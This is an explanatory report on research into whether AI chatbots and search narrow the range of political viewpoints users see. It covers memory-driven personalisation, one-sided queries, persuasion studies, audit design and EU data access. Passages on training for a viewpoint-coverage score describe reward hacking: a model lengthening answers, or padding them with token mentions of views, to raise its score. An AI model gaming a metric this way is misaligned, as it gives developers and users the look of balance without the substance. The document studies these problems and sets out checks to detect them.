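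In the most recent test, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) put five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections to six GPT and Claude models that were current in October. For each question, every model received the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article with a false claim or conspiracy theory. The only difference was a short memory about the user. Hagar scored the first three sources in each answer from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning).

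| Memory about the user | Average change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | The publisher is among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Is a Republican | Sources shift right by 0.125 |
| Is a Democrat | No significant change (−0.035) |
| Is a college professor, or a real estate broker | No significant change |
| Distrusts the mainstream media and suspects problems with the election | Sources shift right by 0.123, and 6.3 more answers per 100 cite the misleading article |
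| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

The shift for Republicans amounts to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. This didn't necessarily narrow what they saw, because all six models favoured left-leaning sources when they had no memory of the user. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the Republican memory moved the score from −0.36 to about −0.12, so a Republican would have got a more even mix of publishers than a user with no memory.

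The effect of distrust varied much more across models. With that memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while none of the three GPT models ever cited it. An answer might cite such an article to correct it rather than to endorse it.

In the 2012 study of Google, by contrast, past searches and clicks made no measurable difference. Hagar concludes that AI agents are closer to personalised social media than to traditional search. This conclusion may be too strong for the products people use, because the test ran in open-source software and placed a single memory directly before the question. A commercial chatbot may store dozens of facts about a user and retrieve none that bear on the election. The test also counted publishers, so it can't show whether the answers contained different viewpoints.

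### Few people open the sources

Readers could recover some missing viewpoints by opening the pages that an answer cites, but they rarely do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, covers the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

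The typical summary was 67 words long, about a sentence longer than the sample congestion charge answer that covered three of the five viewpoints. People who read only the summary see very little of most debates.

The 1% figure has some weaknesses. The researchers repeated the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen something different in March. They recorded at most three sources per summary, so they could have missed clicks on others. Summaries also appeared more often for long searches and for questions, where a short answer may be all a person needs. Still, these problems are unlikely to turn 1% into a large share. In another analysis, which Aral and colleagues cite, the typical share of searches that ended without a click was 80% with AI Overviews and 60% without them.

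Citations can affect readers who never open them. In a large experiment, Aral and colleagues found that links and references made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. The shopkeeper may therefore assume that an answer with links is balanced, without checking.

### People also ask one-sided questions

If people ask more leading questions in a chat than in a search box, a chat system could narrow their views without being sycophantic. Sharma, Liao and Xiao ran the first well-known test of this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024). They assigned 115 Americans to ordinary search, a chatbot, or a chatbot with references. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of documents about universal health care, student debt or funding for sanctuary cities. Participants made at least three queries, wrote a short essay and rated two new articles, one on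 each side.

The researchers labelled each query as favouring the participant's existing view, opposing it or neither. The share of favouring queries exceeded the share of opposing ones by 1.5 percentage points in ordinary search and by 15 and 16 points with the two chatbots. Participants made only three or four queries each, so the difference amounts to about half a query per person. Ordinary search users also favoured their own views when choosing which articles to open, which this measure leaves out. They opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't.

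The more biased queries had little effect on what people concluded. Attitudes barely changed in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided. But the groups differed in how they judged the new articles. Chatbot users agreed more with the article on their own side than with the opposing one, by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. For users of ordinary search, the gap was 0.8 points. This is some evidence that chatbot users were less open to the other side, but each group had only about 40 people.

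In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared the neutral chatbots with versions that agreed or disagreed with the participant.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for own view minus queries against it | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Essay sentences for own view minus sentences against it | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Attitude shift towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

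The agreeing chatbot had a large effect on what people asked next. Their attitudes shifted only slightly, and the difference from the neutral group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The opposing chatbot didn't make people's queries more balanced, although it may have made their essays less one-sided. Participants noticed when a chatbot was biased against them, but those with the agreeing chatbot did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one, which fits Pariser's claim that the filter bubble is invisible.

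Most one-sided queries are probably not deliberate. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question, with 21 studies and 9,906 participants. When people wrote search terms about six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, between 9% and 34% of the terms were one-sided. The terms tended to lean towards the person's prior belief, but only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). In a similar study about food and drink, only 8% of people said they were trying to confirm their beliefs.

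Leung and Urminsky then tested how leading questions affect beliefs. They randomly assigned 774 people to read a ChatGPT 3.5 reply to one of two opposite prompts, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, crime and gas prices were about half a standard deviation apart, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. This suggests that a brief mention of an opposing view, which would raise an answer's viewpoint coverage, may do little to balance the answer.

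The same prompts had similar effects on Google, with differences of 1.39 standard deviations for nuclear energy, 0.54 for gas prices and 0.29 for crime. The figures for the two systems come from separate studies, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the chatbot was consistently worse.

### One-sided answers move opinions, but not always towards the user's side

When an answer changes minds, its content seems to matter more than its tone. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of picking one. The researchers varied the slant of the information and how much the AI flattered the user. Slanted information strongly affected attitudes, while flattery had a smaller but significant effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either. PsyPost's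 *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot presented the same opposing arguments in several styles. On average, people moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards those arguments across all the styles.

A slant can come from the system even when the user asks a neutral question. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports an experiment in which factually accurate AI summaries of historical events subtly shifted readers' opinions. This is evidence for the worry that AI answers homogenise views, since everyone who asked would be pushed in the same direction.

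The evidence that chatbots strengthen existing opinions is weaker. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4 about political issues such as housing and immigration, or about something non-political. The researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen some people's views and weaken others'. It made people less confident, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it made anyone more confident, which is what an echo chamber should do. This may be because people who were already confident had little room to become more so. A single conversation also can't show what months of agreement would do.

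Chatbots can also broaden what people take into account. In another study by Leung and Urminsky, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got the most relevant answer to their question, and half got a balanced answer of similar length that included several perspectives. The second group's beliefs about ageing ended up about 0.4 standard deviations more positive than the first group's. People found both kinds of answer equally useful and relevant, which is promising for developers who might fear that users dislike broad answers. But the study doesn't show that the second group's beliefs were more accurate, or that they could explain the opposing arguments.

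Chatbots that defy partisan expectations may help too. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that took the user's political side but disagreed with them, and chatbots that took the other side but agreed with them. These conversations reduced polarisation.

### How this evidence compares with the evidence on feeds

The evidence on exposure to generative answers is fairly good in one respect, judged by the standards that critics applied to the filter bubble. Controlled tests by several teams show that a stated belief, an identity or a memory can change what an answer includes when everything else stays the same. These tests don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where most questions aren't political and many users reveal nothing relevant.

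The evidence on belief is weaker, mainly because the experiments are short. Sharma and colleagues measured attitudes within a session of about 20 minutes, and Leung and Urminsky measured beliefs right after people read the answers. The Facebook experiment on like-minded content, by contrast, lasted three months. An effect of half a standard deviation is much larger than any the Facebook experiment could have missed, but it might fade within days. It also concerns subjects such as gas prices, on which few people have firm opinions.

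The comparison groups are also a problem. Most of the larger effects come from comparing one slanted answer with another, which shows that slant matters but not that chatbots supply more of it than other sources do. Sharma and colleagues compared chatbots with ordinary search and found no difference in attitudes.

The best-known effects on users' views come from chatbots built to persuade. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also used persuasion strategies, and participants rated their attitudes again immediately afterwards. Such studies set a rough upper limit on how much an ordinary answer might change a user's views in one sitting. They provide little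 evidence about sycophancy, because arguing against the user is the opposite of sycophancy.

The number of people who ask chatbots about politics also limits the effect on the public. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered US voters, in which 15% said they planned to get political information from chatbots. If all of them moved four points in the same direction, the average for all voters would move by 0.6 points. If each moved four points further towards their own side, the average might not move, but the two sides would be further apart.

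## How should an audit of viewpoint range be designed?

Several of the disagreements described so far arose because researchers counted different things, tested different versions of a product or chose different baselines. A researcher can avoid many of these problems by making the main choices before collecting any answers. The eight steps below give an order for doing so. (A "draw" is one answer to one question, so asking the same question ten times gives ten draws.)

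1. State the claim so that the data could contradict it. "Chatbots narrow public debate" is too vague. "On contested questions about city policy, one answer from this chatbot contains fewer viewpoints than the first page of Google results" specifies what to count and which baseline to use. It also makes clear which kind of narrowing is at issue, since a test for fragmentation can miss homogenisation.

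2. Sample questions that people really ask, and write several paraphrases of each. With only one wording, nobody can tell whether viewpoint D is missing because of the system or because of the wording. Paraphrases should keep the meaning, so a leading question about how much trade shops will lose belongs in a separate test. The researcher should also mark each question as contested, settled or a mixture, because a wide range of views is desirable only where the question is open.

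3. Fix the reference set, and the weight of each viewpoint, before reading any answers. A list taken from the answers themselves would lack any viewpoint that every system omits, which is the most serious kind of omission. If a system later produces a sensible view that isn't on the list, the researcher can report it separately.

4. Collect answers from the live product as well as the programming interface (API). The API is easier to automate and repeat, but the product may add web search, memory or standing instructions. Collect several draws per wording, on different dates, from different places, and with both new and long-used accounts. Change one of these at a time, or the cause of a difference will be unclear. Save the cited pages too, since they may change.

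5. Have an LLM judge check each answer against the reference set, and have people code a random sample without seeing the judge's labels. Report agreement separately for each viewpoint and each system. A judge that is right 90% of the time overall could still miss most mentions of E.

6. Calculate range within single answers, across repeated draws and across systems. As the example below shows, a system can do well at one level and badly at another.

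7. Compare the results with at least two baselines, such as a page of search results and the same number of texts by people. A system may look narrow against one and ordinary against the other.

8. Give the uncertainty by question, and show the worst cases. Many draws of one question reveal little about other questions, and an average can hide answers that leave out most of the debate.

### Two systems and five viewpoints

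Suppose a researcher asks two systems about the congestion charge ten times each. Every answer from System X includes viewpoints A, B and C. Each answer from System Y includes two viewpoints, but the pair varies, and all five viewpoints appear at least once across the ten answers.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint coverage per answer | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Viewpoint coverage over ten draws | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1.0 |

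X is better for a resident who asks once, because they see three viewpoints instead of two. Asking X again adds no new viewpoints. If Y is equally likely to choose any pair of viewpoints each time, a resident who asks n times sees an average of 5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) different viewpoints, which is 2 after asking once, 3.2 after twice and 3.9 after three times. So Y is slightly better on average for anyone who asks twice.

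Y also has an advantage for the city as a whole, because each viewpoint reaches about 40% of residents, while with X nobody hears of D or E from the system. The 40% figure depends on the pairs being equally likely. Y would also score 1.0 over ten draws if it mentioned A nine times, C eight times and each of the others once, so a researcher should report how often each viewpoint appears as well as the total.

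Ten draws are also too few to conclude that X never mentions D. If X mentioned D in a quarter of its answers, there would still be a 6% chance that none of the ten draws would mention it. After ten draws without D, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of X's answers that mention D is about 26%. It takes 59 draws without a mention to bring this limit down to 5%.

The judge's errors can make a rare viewpoint look common. If people have checked a sample, the researcher can estimate the true share of answers that contain a viewpoint:

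true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge marks E as present in 20% of Y's answers. In the sample that people checked, it marked E as present in 90% of the answers that contained it and 15% of those that did not. The estimated true share is (0.20 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or about 7%. Such corrections are uncertain if people checked only a few answers.

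### What a 2024 election audit controlled for

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, carried out several of these steps before two elections in 2024. They counted mentions of politicians, parties and political issues rather than viewpoints, but a viewpoint audit could collect data in much the same way.

They used bots to query Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the week before the European Parliament election in June, and again before the US presidential election in November. Each bot was an automated Firefox browser that typed at a human pace and scrolled through the results. They also tested two chatbots, Copilot (with web access) and ChatGPT (without).

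| Possible cause of a difference | What the researchers did about it |
|---|---|
| Location | Sent traffic through home internet connections in five European countries and 15 US counties |
| Time | Ran the same query from all locations at once |
| Earlier searches | Opened a fresh browser for every query |
| Language | Matched the browser's language to the place, and had people check translated queries |
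| Leading questions | Named no party or politician in the query |
| Random variation | Ran several bots with identical settings |

The roughly 4,360 queries often used to describe the audit are the first pages collected from search engines, 1,455 for the European election and 2,903 for the American one. The paper has far fewer chatbot answers, 205 according to its introduction and 174 according to its methods section.

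The controls were also weaker for chatbots. In Europe, people collected about 45% of the answers by hand, and the researchers got other ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's API. They represented each country mainly by its language, so they can't fully separate the effects of place and language. Refusal rates varied by country and by whether the question went through the API, so an audit that used only the API could misjudge what users of the product see. An audit that uses only fresh browsers would miss the answers a chatbot gives logged-in users when it has stored memories about them.

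The comparisons with several baselines are the most useful part of the design. In Europe, the radical right's share of party mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its share of seats after the previous election and 17 points above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also overrepresented the radical right relative to polls and past election results, but not relative to media coverage. It would therefore seem to favour the radical right if polls were the only baseline, but to reflect the news if media coverage were.

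One category can also account for much of a result. In the US data, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. When Damião and colleagues left out the economy, which was important to voters generally, the figure fell to 62%.

They didn't measure tone, so an article that attacked a radical-right party counted the same as one that praised it. For search engines, they used only headlines and web addresses. To measure viewpoints, a researcher would have to read the pages.

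### Why more draws can't replace more questions

The 4,358 result pages came from only six search queries for Europe (in English and local languages) and 12 for the US. Bots that ran the same query at the same time got nearly identical results, with variance typically below 5% of that between queries. Damião and colleagues therefore averaged these duplicates and treated each query as one observation in their main check on the results.

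To see how much this matters, suppose an audit has 100 questions with ten draws each. Average coverage differs between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, and draws of the same question differ with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of overall coverage is

√(0.25²/100 + 0.10²/1,000) = 0.025

so the 95% margin of error is about ±0.05. A researcher who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report ±0.017, about a third of the correct figure. Collecting 100 draws per question instead of ten would barely change the margin, while having 400 questions instead of 100 would halve it. Extra draws are still useful for finding rare viewpoints on a particular question.

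Damião and colleagues used a sign-flip test when they had between three and 29 queries. If a system matched the baseline, each query would be as likely to fall above it as below it. They therefore randomly flipped the signs of the differences from the baseline thousands of times and checked how often the average was at least as far from zero as the observed one. With four queries there are 16 combinations of signs, so even if all four differences have the same sign, the p-value can't be below 2/16, or 0.125. An audit needs at least six queries for this test to give a p-value below 0.05.

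The lowest-scoring questions should be retested before publication. If a researcher picks the ten lowest-scoring questions out of 100, some will have scored low partly because of which answers happened to be sampled. Collecting new answers to those ten shows which questions consistently produce a narrow range of viewpoints. The researcher can then publish the answers to those questions and name the viewpoints they leave out.

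### What happens when developers train for the measure

Once a score for viewpoint range exists, developers can train a system to raise it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* shows both the benefits and the risks. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Here the score had three parts:

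- up to 1.5 points for viewpoint coverage
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of the answer's viewpoints that don't repeat one another
- up to 0.2 points for following a set format

The software used embeddings to match the answer's viewpoints with those in the reference set. Each viewpoint in the answer could match only one in the set, because otherwise a vague sentence could count as a match for several.

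When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, the answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps. They describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. On questions with five reference viewpoints, the longer answers scored slightly lower on coverage (53.9, compared with 54.6 with the reward) and lower on uniqueness (91.4%, compared with 97.7%). Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage raised uniqueness to 99.0% but reduced the coverage score to 43.7, because the models' views were distinct but less often in the reference set.

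The trained models improved much more on questions like those in their training data than on OvertonBench, the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

| Model | Questions similar to the training data | Adjusted version of OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several perspectives | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
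| Qwen3-8B, after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The smaller model's score rose by 72% on the first test and 10% on the second. The scales differ, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the ranking also changes, with both trained models beating GPT-5.4 on the first test and neither beating it on the second. The training widened the range of viewpoints in the models' answers somewhat, but the first test probably exaggerates the gain. Language models also wrote that test's reference viewpoints, which people then reviewed, so the trained models may partly have learned to reproduce another model's account of the debate.

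Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers in this adjusted version, so the scores in the second column can't be compared with the human-rated ones from Poole-Dayan and colleagues. If the judge's model or instructions change at the same time as the system, either change could explain a higher score. An auditor should keep an unchanged copy of the judge and its prompt. Whenever the judge or prompt changes, the auditor should score the old and new systems with both the old and new versions of the judge.

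Developers can also try to widen answers by changing what the system retrieves. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, found that retrieving more varied pages did not by itself lead to more varied answers. Their own system works in a loop:

1. It writes an answer and summarises the viewpoints so far.
2. The model proposes a viewpoint that the earlier answers haven't covered well.
3. The system searches for pages about that viewpoint, and ranks pages lower if they resemble those it has already used.
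4. The model writes a new answer from that viewpoint and then revises it to fit the original question.

This roughly doubled diversity compared with asking the model directly, with little loss of quality as rated by an LLM judge. But Hu and colleagues measured diversity over a set of answers, and each new answer is built around one viewpoint. Such a system could resemble Y in the example above, with a wide range across all answers but a narrow range for someone who asks once. One of their measures divides the number of distinct claims by the total number of claims. If each mention of a viewpoint is one claim, X would score 3/30, or 0.10, and Y would score 5/20, or 0.25, even though someone who asks once would learn more from X.

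They also combine diversity and quality in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For example, a diversity of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 give 0.18. This penalises nonsense, but it may not penalise token mentions of a viewpoint. Their judge rates accuracy, evidence, consistency and relevance, and a short, accurate clause about each viewpoint could score well on all four.

### How to detect token views

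Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to maximise viewpoint coverage, and it answers the congestion charge question like this:

> Opinions differ. Some people point to air quality, while others mention buses, fairness, shops or street design.

A lenient judge might find all five viewpoints here, but a resident would learn almost nothing about any of them. The sentence doesn't show which side the "fairness" argument supports. Several checks would expose this kind of padding.

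- Count a viewpoint only if the answer gives both the position and the reason. Coverage of the example then falls from 100% to 0%.
- Measure coverage in the first 100 words as well as in the whole answer. A system that gains coverage only by writing more will improve on the second score but not the first.
- Report how many words and claims the least developed viewpoint gets. An average could hide four token mentions behind one long argument.
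- Score validity next to coverage, so that invented views count against the answer.
- Ask people who hold each viewpoint whether the answer represents it fairly, and ask people who don't know the debate to explain the viewpoints after reading. If they can't explain E, the mention of E did little for them.
- Include settled questions. A system trained to add views everywhere will probably add refuted ones there.
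- Keep some questions and reference sets secret, and replace them regularly. A much higher score on the published questions suggests that the developer has trained for the test.

An audit can run the first two checks on every answer. The tests with readers take more resources, but they give the most direct evidence of whether a mention is useful, and a small sample would be enough to check the scores from the first two.

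### What outside auditors can obtain

Anyone can type questions into a chatbot and save the answers, as Allaham and Diakopoulos did. Automating the collection may conflict with a company's terms of use, which can also limit how people use answers from an API. The terms differ between companies and change over time, so an auditor should check them before starting and keep a dated copy. If the terms prohibit automated collection, people can collect answers by hand, or users can donate their own conversations. None of these methods shows which pages a system found and then discarded.

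The European Union's Digital Services Act may eventually give researchers more. It places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the Act on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, so they don't yet apply in early December 2026.

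The duties include an annual independent audit, but the companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The companies must also assess risks to society, which under the Act include risks to media pluralism. An audit of viewpoint range would fit well in that part of the assessment.

It is less clear which ChatGPT answers the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that it rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many answers involve no search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. If it does not count, researchers might get data only on answers that draw on the web, not on those that come from the model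 alone.

The Act gives researchers two routes to data.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Publicly accessible | Not public |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits, without vetting | Vetted researchers at research institutions |
| Where the application goes | To the company | To a national regulator |

The Irish regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to check whether public data would be enough before they apply for vetted status. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Companies and researchers also disagree about what counts as public. This could be a particular problem for chatbots, because an answer usually appears only to the person who asked for it.

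The second route could be more valuable for a viewpoint audit. A researcher might request records of which pages ChatGPT retrieved and which it used, to find out whether E was lost in the search or in the writing. The conditions are strict. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must study risks that the Act covers and publish their results free of charge. They must also be independent of commercial interests and meet data security standards. They need a separate application for each company, which makes systems harder to compare.

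So far this route has produced little. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had not approved any, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. In one pending case, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine write as if the group already had access, but that doesn't fit Weller's account.

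DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes an application for TikTok data that failed on five of seven criteria, including proof of independence and of data security. The decision took about 80 working days. At that pace, an application for ChatGPT data submitted at the start of January 2027 would get a decision in late April or May, and OpenAI might have replaced the model by then.
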